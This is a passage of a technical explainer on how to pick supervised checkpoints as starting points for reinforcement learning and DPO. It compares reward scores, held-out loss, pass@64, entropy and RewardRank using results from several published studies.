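The same calculation works for a reward model's scores. If a checkpoint's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the best of 16 answers is expected to score about $m + 1.77s$. A checkpoint with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 reaches 1.35, and one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches 1.69. But some of that spread may be scoring error. A checkpoint that varies its formatting will get a high best-of-16 score if the reward model overrates one of the formats, so it's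 worth reading some of the top-scoring answers. Chang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can't reveal the spread. Their accuracy figures are therefore little help in predicting which checkpoint would gain most from further training.

### Where OpenAI started reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues chose their supervised baselines by reward score, but they prepared the starting models for reinforcement learning differently. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 2 epochs instead of 16, and mixed in 10% pretraining data because they found it helped the later reinforcement learning. They tried five learning rates at the two smaller sizes and three at the largest, and for each size picked the one with low losses on both the demonstration and pretraining validation sets. The chosen rate was about half the corresponding baseline's at 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, and slightly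 higher than the baseline's at 6 billion.

The researchers who found that reward score predicted human preferences better than validation loss still used validation loss to choose the models they would train further. This is consistent with their finding, because the starting models only had to lead to good answers later, while the baselines had to give good answers in the final comparison. But their choice doesn't show that validation loss is the better rule for starting models, since models chosen by reward score might have done just as well.

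The supervised starting model continued to influence training during reinforcement learning, which ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 distinct prompts. Each episode generated one answer, so each prompt got about eight. If the starting model would write a particular good answer once in a hundred tries, eight tries have only an 8% chance of producing it, though training on other prompts may make such answers more common. The penalty for drifting was also measured against the starting model, so answers that were very unlikely under that model carried a large penalty throughout training.

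In their book-summary project, Wu and colleagues also typically started reinforcement learning from their best supervised model, even though their best model for summarising short passages had sometimes already been through reinforcement learning. They repeated reward-model training and reinforcement learning over many rounds, collecting new comparisons on answers from whichever model was currently best. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on answers that have scored well so far, so a supervised model produces more varied answers to learn from. Starting from a supervised model also avoids carrying forward habits that an earlier reward model overrated.

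### Predicting the result after reinforcement learning

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well a supervised model's score predicts its score after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral NeMo and Qwen3) on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained each resulting model further with GRPO. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, so they used no reward model. They repeated the reinforcement learning at least four times for each recipe and reported the best performance. Unless a single benchmark is named, the scores below are accuracies averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem. The study used more than a million GPU hours.

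High scores after supervised training did not reliably predict high scores after reinforcement learning. Mistral's supervised score kept rising when the researchers repeated the same examples for up to four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Repeating examples raised Qwen3's supervised score well above the base model's but made its final score worse. Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect on Llama and Mistral. These solutions were close to what the models already wrote, so the supervised scores rose quickly, but the models then gained much less from reinforcement learning than models trained on a random selection. In one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower before reinforcement learning, and 5.94% higher after it, than Llama trained on repeated examples.

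However, some repetition could be better than none. With the same amount of compute, two epochs on half as many unique examples did better than one epoch on the full set in most of their experiments, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The researchers then looked for measures that would predict the final score better. One was the loss on held-out solutions. The other was pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. They estimated it from $n = 256$ answers per problem, of which $c$ were correct:

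$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 4 correct answers out of 256, a single attempt succeeds 1.6% of the time, but pass@64 is 69%. A model can therefore score well on problems it rarely solves, and reinforcement learning can build on those rare successes.

This table gives the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of the models after reinforcement learning:

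| What varied between the supervised models | Base model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples were used | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Which examples were used | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

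The dashes mark cases where the losses weren't comparable, because each training set came with its own kind of held-out solution.

In one set of Llama models, the supervised score still explained 43% of the variance in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. By the selection formula from the previous section, picking the model with the highest supervised score would achieve about two thirds of the gain that a perfect predictor would.

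Kang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to five randomly chosen models and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. When the amount of data and the number of epochs varied, predictions based on the supervised score explained 57% of the variance in the final scores of the Llama models, compared with 88% for held-out loss and 87% for pass@64. For Mistral, the corresponding figures were 29%, 79% and 57%, and they changed greatly depending on which five models were chosen.

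Each comparison covered only 10 to 17 supervised models. With 10 models, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.95, which includes the 0.92 for pass@64. The better evidence is that pass@64 beat the supervised score in all four rows, on the same models each time. The table leaves out Qwen3 because its models' final scores were too close together to rank usefully.

Held-out loss is surprisingly useful for choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning, even though it is a poor measure of the checkpoint's current answers. In long runs, the model becomes overconfident, which helps to raise the loss. This overconfidence does little harm to a single answer, and the supervised score may even improve, but it leaves fewer alternatives to try during reinforcement learning. A rise in loss is therefore a useful warning that the model may have less to gain from further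 training.

Kang and colleagues suggest using held-out loss to discard models that have both a low score and a high loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64, instead of simply keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss. A team that needs a forecast can run reinforcement learning from a few supervised models and fit a line to the results. It can't cut much compute by watching only the first part of each run, because the model that improves fastest early on doesn't always end up the best. Pass@64 also takes a lot of compute, since it requires at least 64 answers to every problem.

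These results are all from mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. For open-ended writing, the nearest equivalent to pass@64 is the highest reward score among many responses to each prompt, and how useful that measure is depends on how good the reward model is.

### Variety as a stopping rule

A cheaper approach is to measure variety directly. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, also found on mathematical reasoning tasks that the supervised checkpoint with the highest evaluation score often wasn't the best start. They propose stopping supervised training when the model's answers are most varied. One of their measures is the entropy of the model's predictions,

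$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Another is self-BLEU, which measures how much wording a model's own answers have in common, so a lower value means more variety. Checkpoints at peak diversity consistently led to better results after reinforcement learning.

In the earlier example of two equally good openings, the early checkpoint gave each good opening a probability of 0.45 and a bad opening 0.10, for an entropy of 0.95. The later checkpoint gave the same three openings 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, for an entropy of 0.36. It opens badly much less often, but it also rarely uses one of the good openings.

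Entropy counts bad alternatives as well as good ones, so some of the early checkpoint's higher entropy comes from the bad opening. A model that wrote random words would have the highest entropy. Entropy is therefore most useful for comparing checkpoints that already give reasonable answers. Pass@64 is less prone to this problem because variety raises it only if some of the answers are correct.

Li, Huzhang and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call distributional forgetting, in which a model drifts too far from its pretrained version even before it overfits in the usual sense. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) traces the loss of earlier knowledge mainly to training tokens to which the pretrained model assigned low probability. Those tokens also cause the largest updates. Training pushes up the score of a reference token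 with a probability of 0.01 about ten times as strongly as it does for a token with a probability of 0.9. One way to limit the drift is to mix pretraining data into the supervised run, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

Teams can also change the supervised training itself instead of choosing among its checkpoints. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger supervised checkpoints could end up significantly worse than weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning. It attributes this to example solutions that often come from another model and contain steps the model in training would rarely take by itself. To correct for this mismatch, the paper proposes weighting parts of the examples differently in the loss. This method raised the chance of success within eight attempts by up to 30 percentage points on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics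 competition with only 30 problems, so the largest gain was about nine more problems solved.

### Reference models in preference training

The best-known method for training directly on human comparisons is DPO (direct preference optimisation). *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, in which the supervised model is both the starting point and a fixed reference. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

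$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_s(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_s(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_s$ is the supervised model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the new model back. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair, even if the supervised model strongly favours the rejected answer.

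Because the loss measures only the change from the reference, the choice of reference affects where training ends. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training continues until the loss on a pair reaches 0.47. The odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have then grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, whatever they were at the start. If the supervised model wrote the preferred answer a tenth as often as the rejected one, the trained model writes it about 15 times as often. If the supervised model wrote it a thousandth as often, the trained model still writes the rejected answer almost seven times as often as the preferred one.

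*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has overlooked the question of which model should serve as the reference. In *Select Before Use* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues found that the choice of supervised checkpoint substantially affected the final model, and that taking the one with the lowest validation loss often failed. They argue that supervised training teaches a model to imitate one answer, while preference training needs a model that can tell a better answer from a worse one. Validation loss is calculated without the rejected answer, so it can't measure the gap between the two answers. A mean reward score can't either, because it covers only the answers that the checkpoint writes.

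The paper's own measure, RewardRank, estimates how well a checkpoint already agrees with the preference data and needs no extra training. On Zephyr, a popular training recipe, choosing the reference checkpoint this way raised the length-corrected win rate by up to 67.6% over baselines. This gain is relative, so a baseline of 20% would rise to about 34%.

Kang and colleagues' success with held-out loss need not contradict this. They ranked models trained on different amounts of data for different numbers of epochs, and a measure that ranks such models well can still miss the best checkpoint of a single run. Their reinforcement learning also had no penalty for drifting from the supervised model, which therefore served only as a starting point. Finally, they judged the final models by whether answers were correct, a criterion closer to the example solutions than a win rate is.

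### Checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also produces checkpoints to choose from. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a rule that uses only the training log. For each checkpoint, it takes the questions from the most recent training steps, finds the few per cent on which the model gave its own answers the lowest average log-probability, and averages the rewards on those. The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest average. This takes almost no extra computation because the training software already records the necessary data.

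They tested the rule on three models with at most a billion parameters, using GRPO on mathematics problems and saving 10 checkpoints per run. After training on GSM8K, the checkpoint chosen by the rule beat the final one in 8 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and did worse in the other 4. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three repeats of each run. On one benchmark of 50 problems, for example, the smallest model scored 7.5 ± 6.1% at the chosen checkpoint and 6.7 ± 2.9% at the final one.

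A more familiar rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest average reward on held-out questions. In the same results, the checkpoint chosen this way beat the final one in 6 of the 12 combinations and lost in the other 6.
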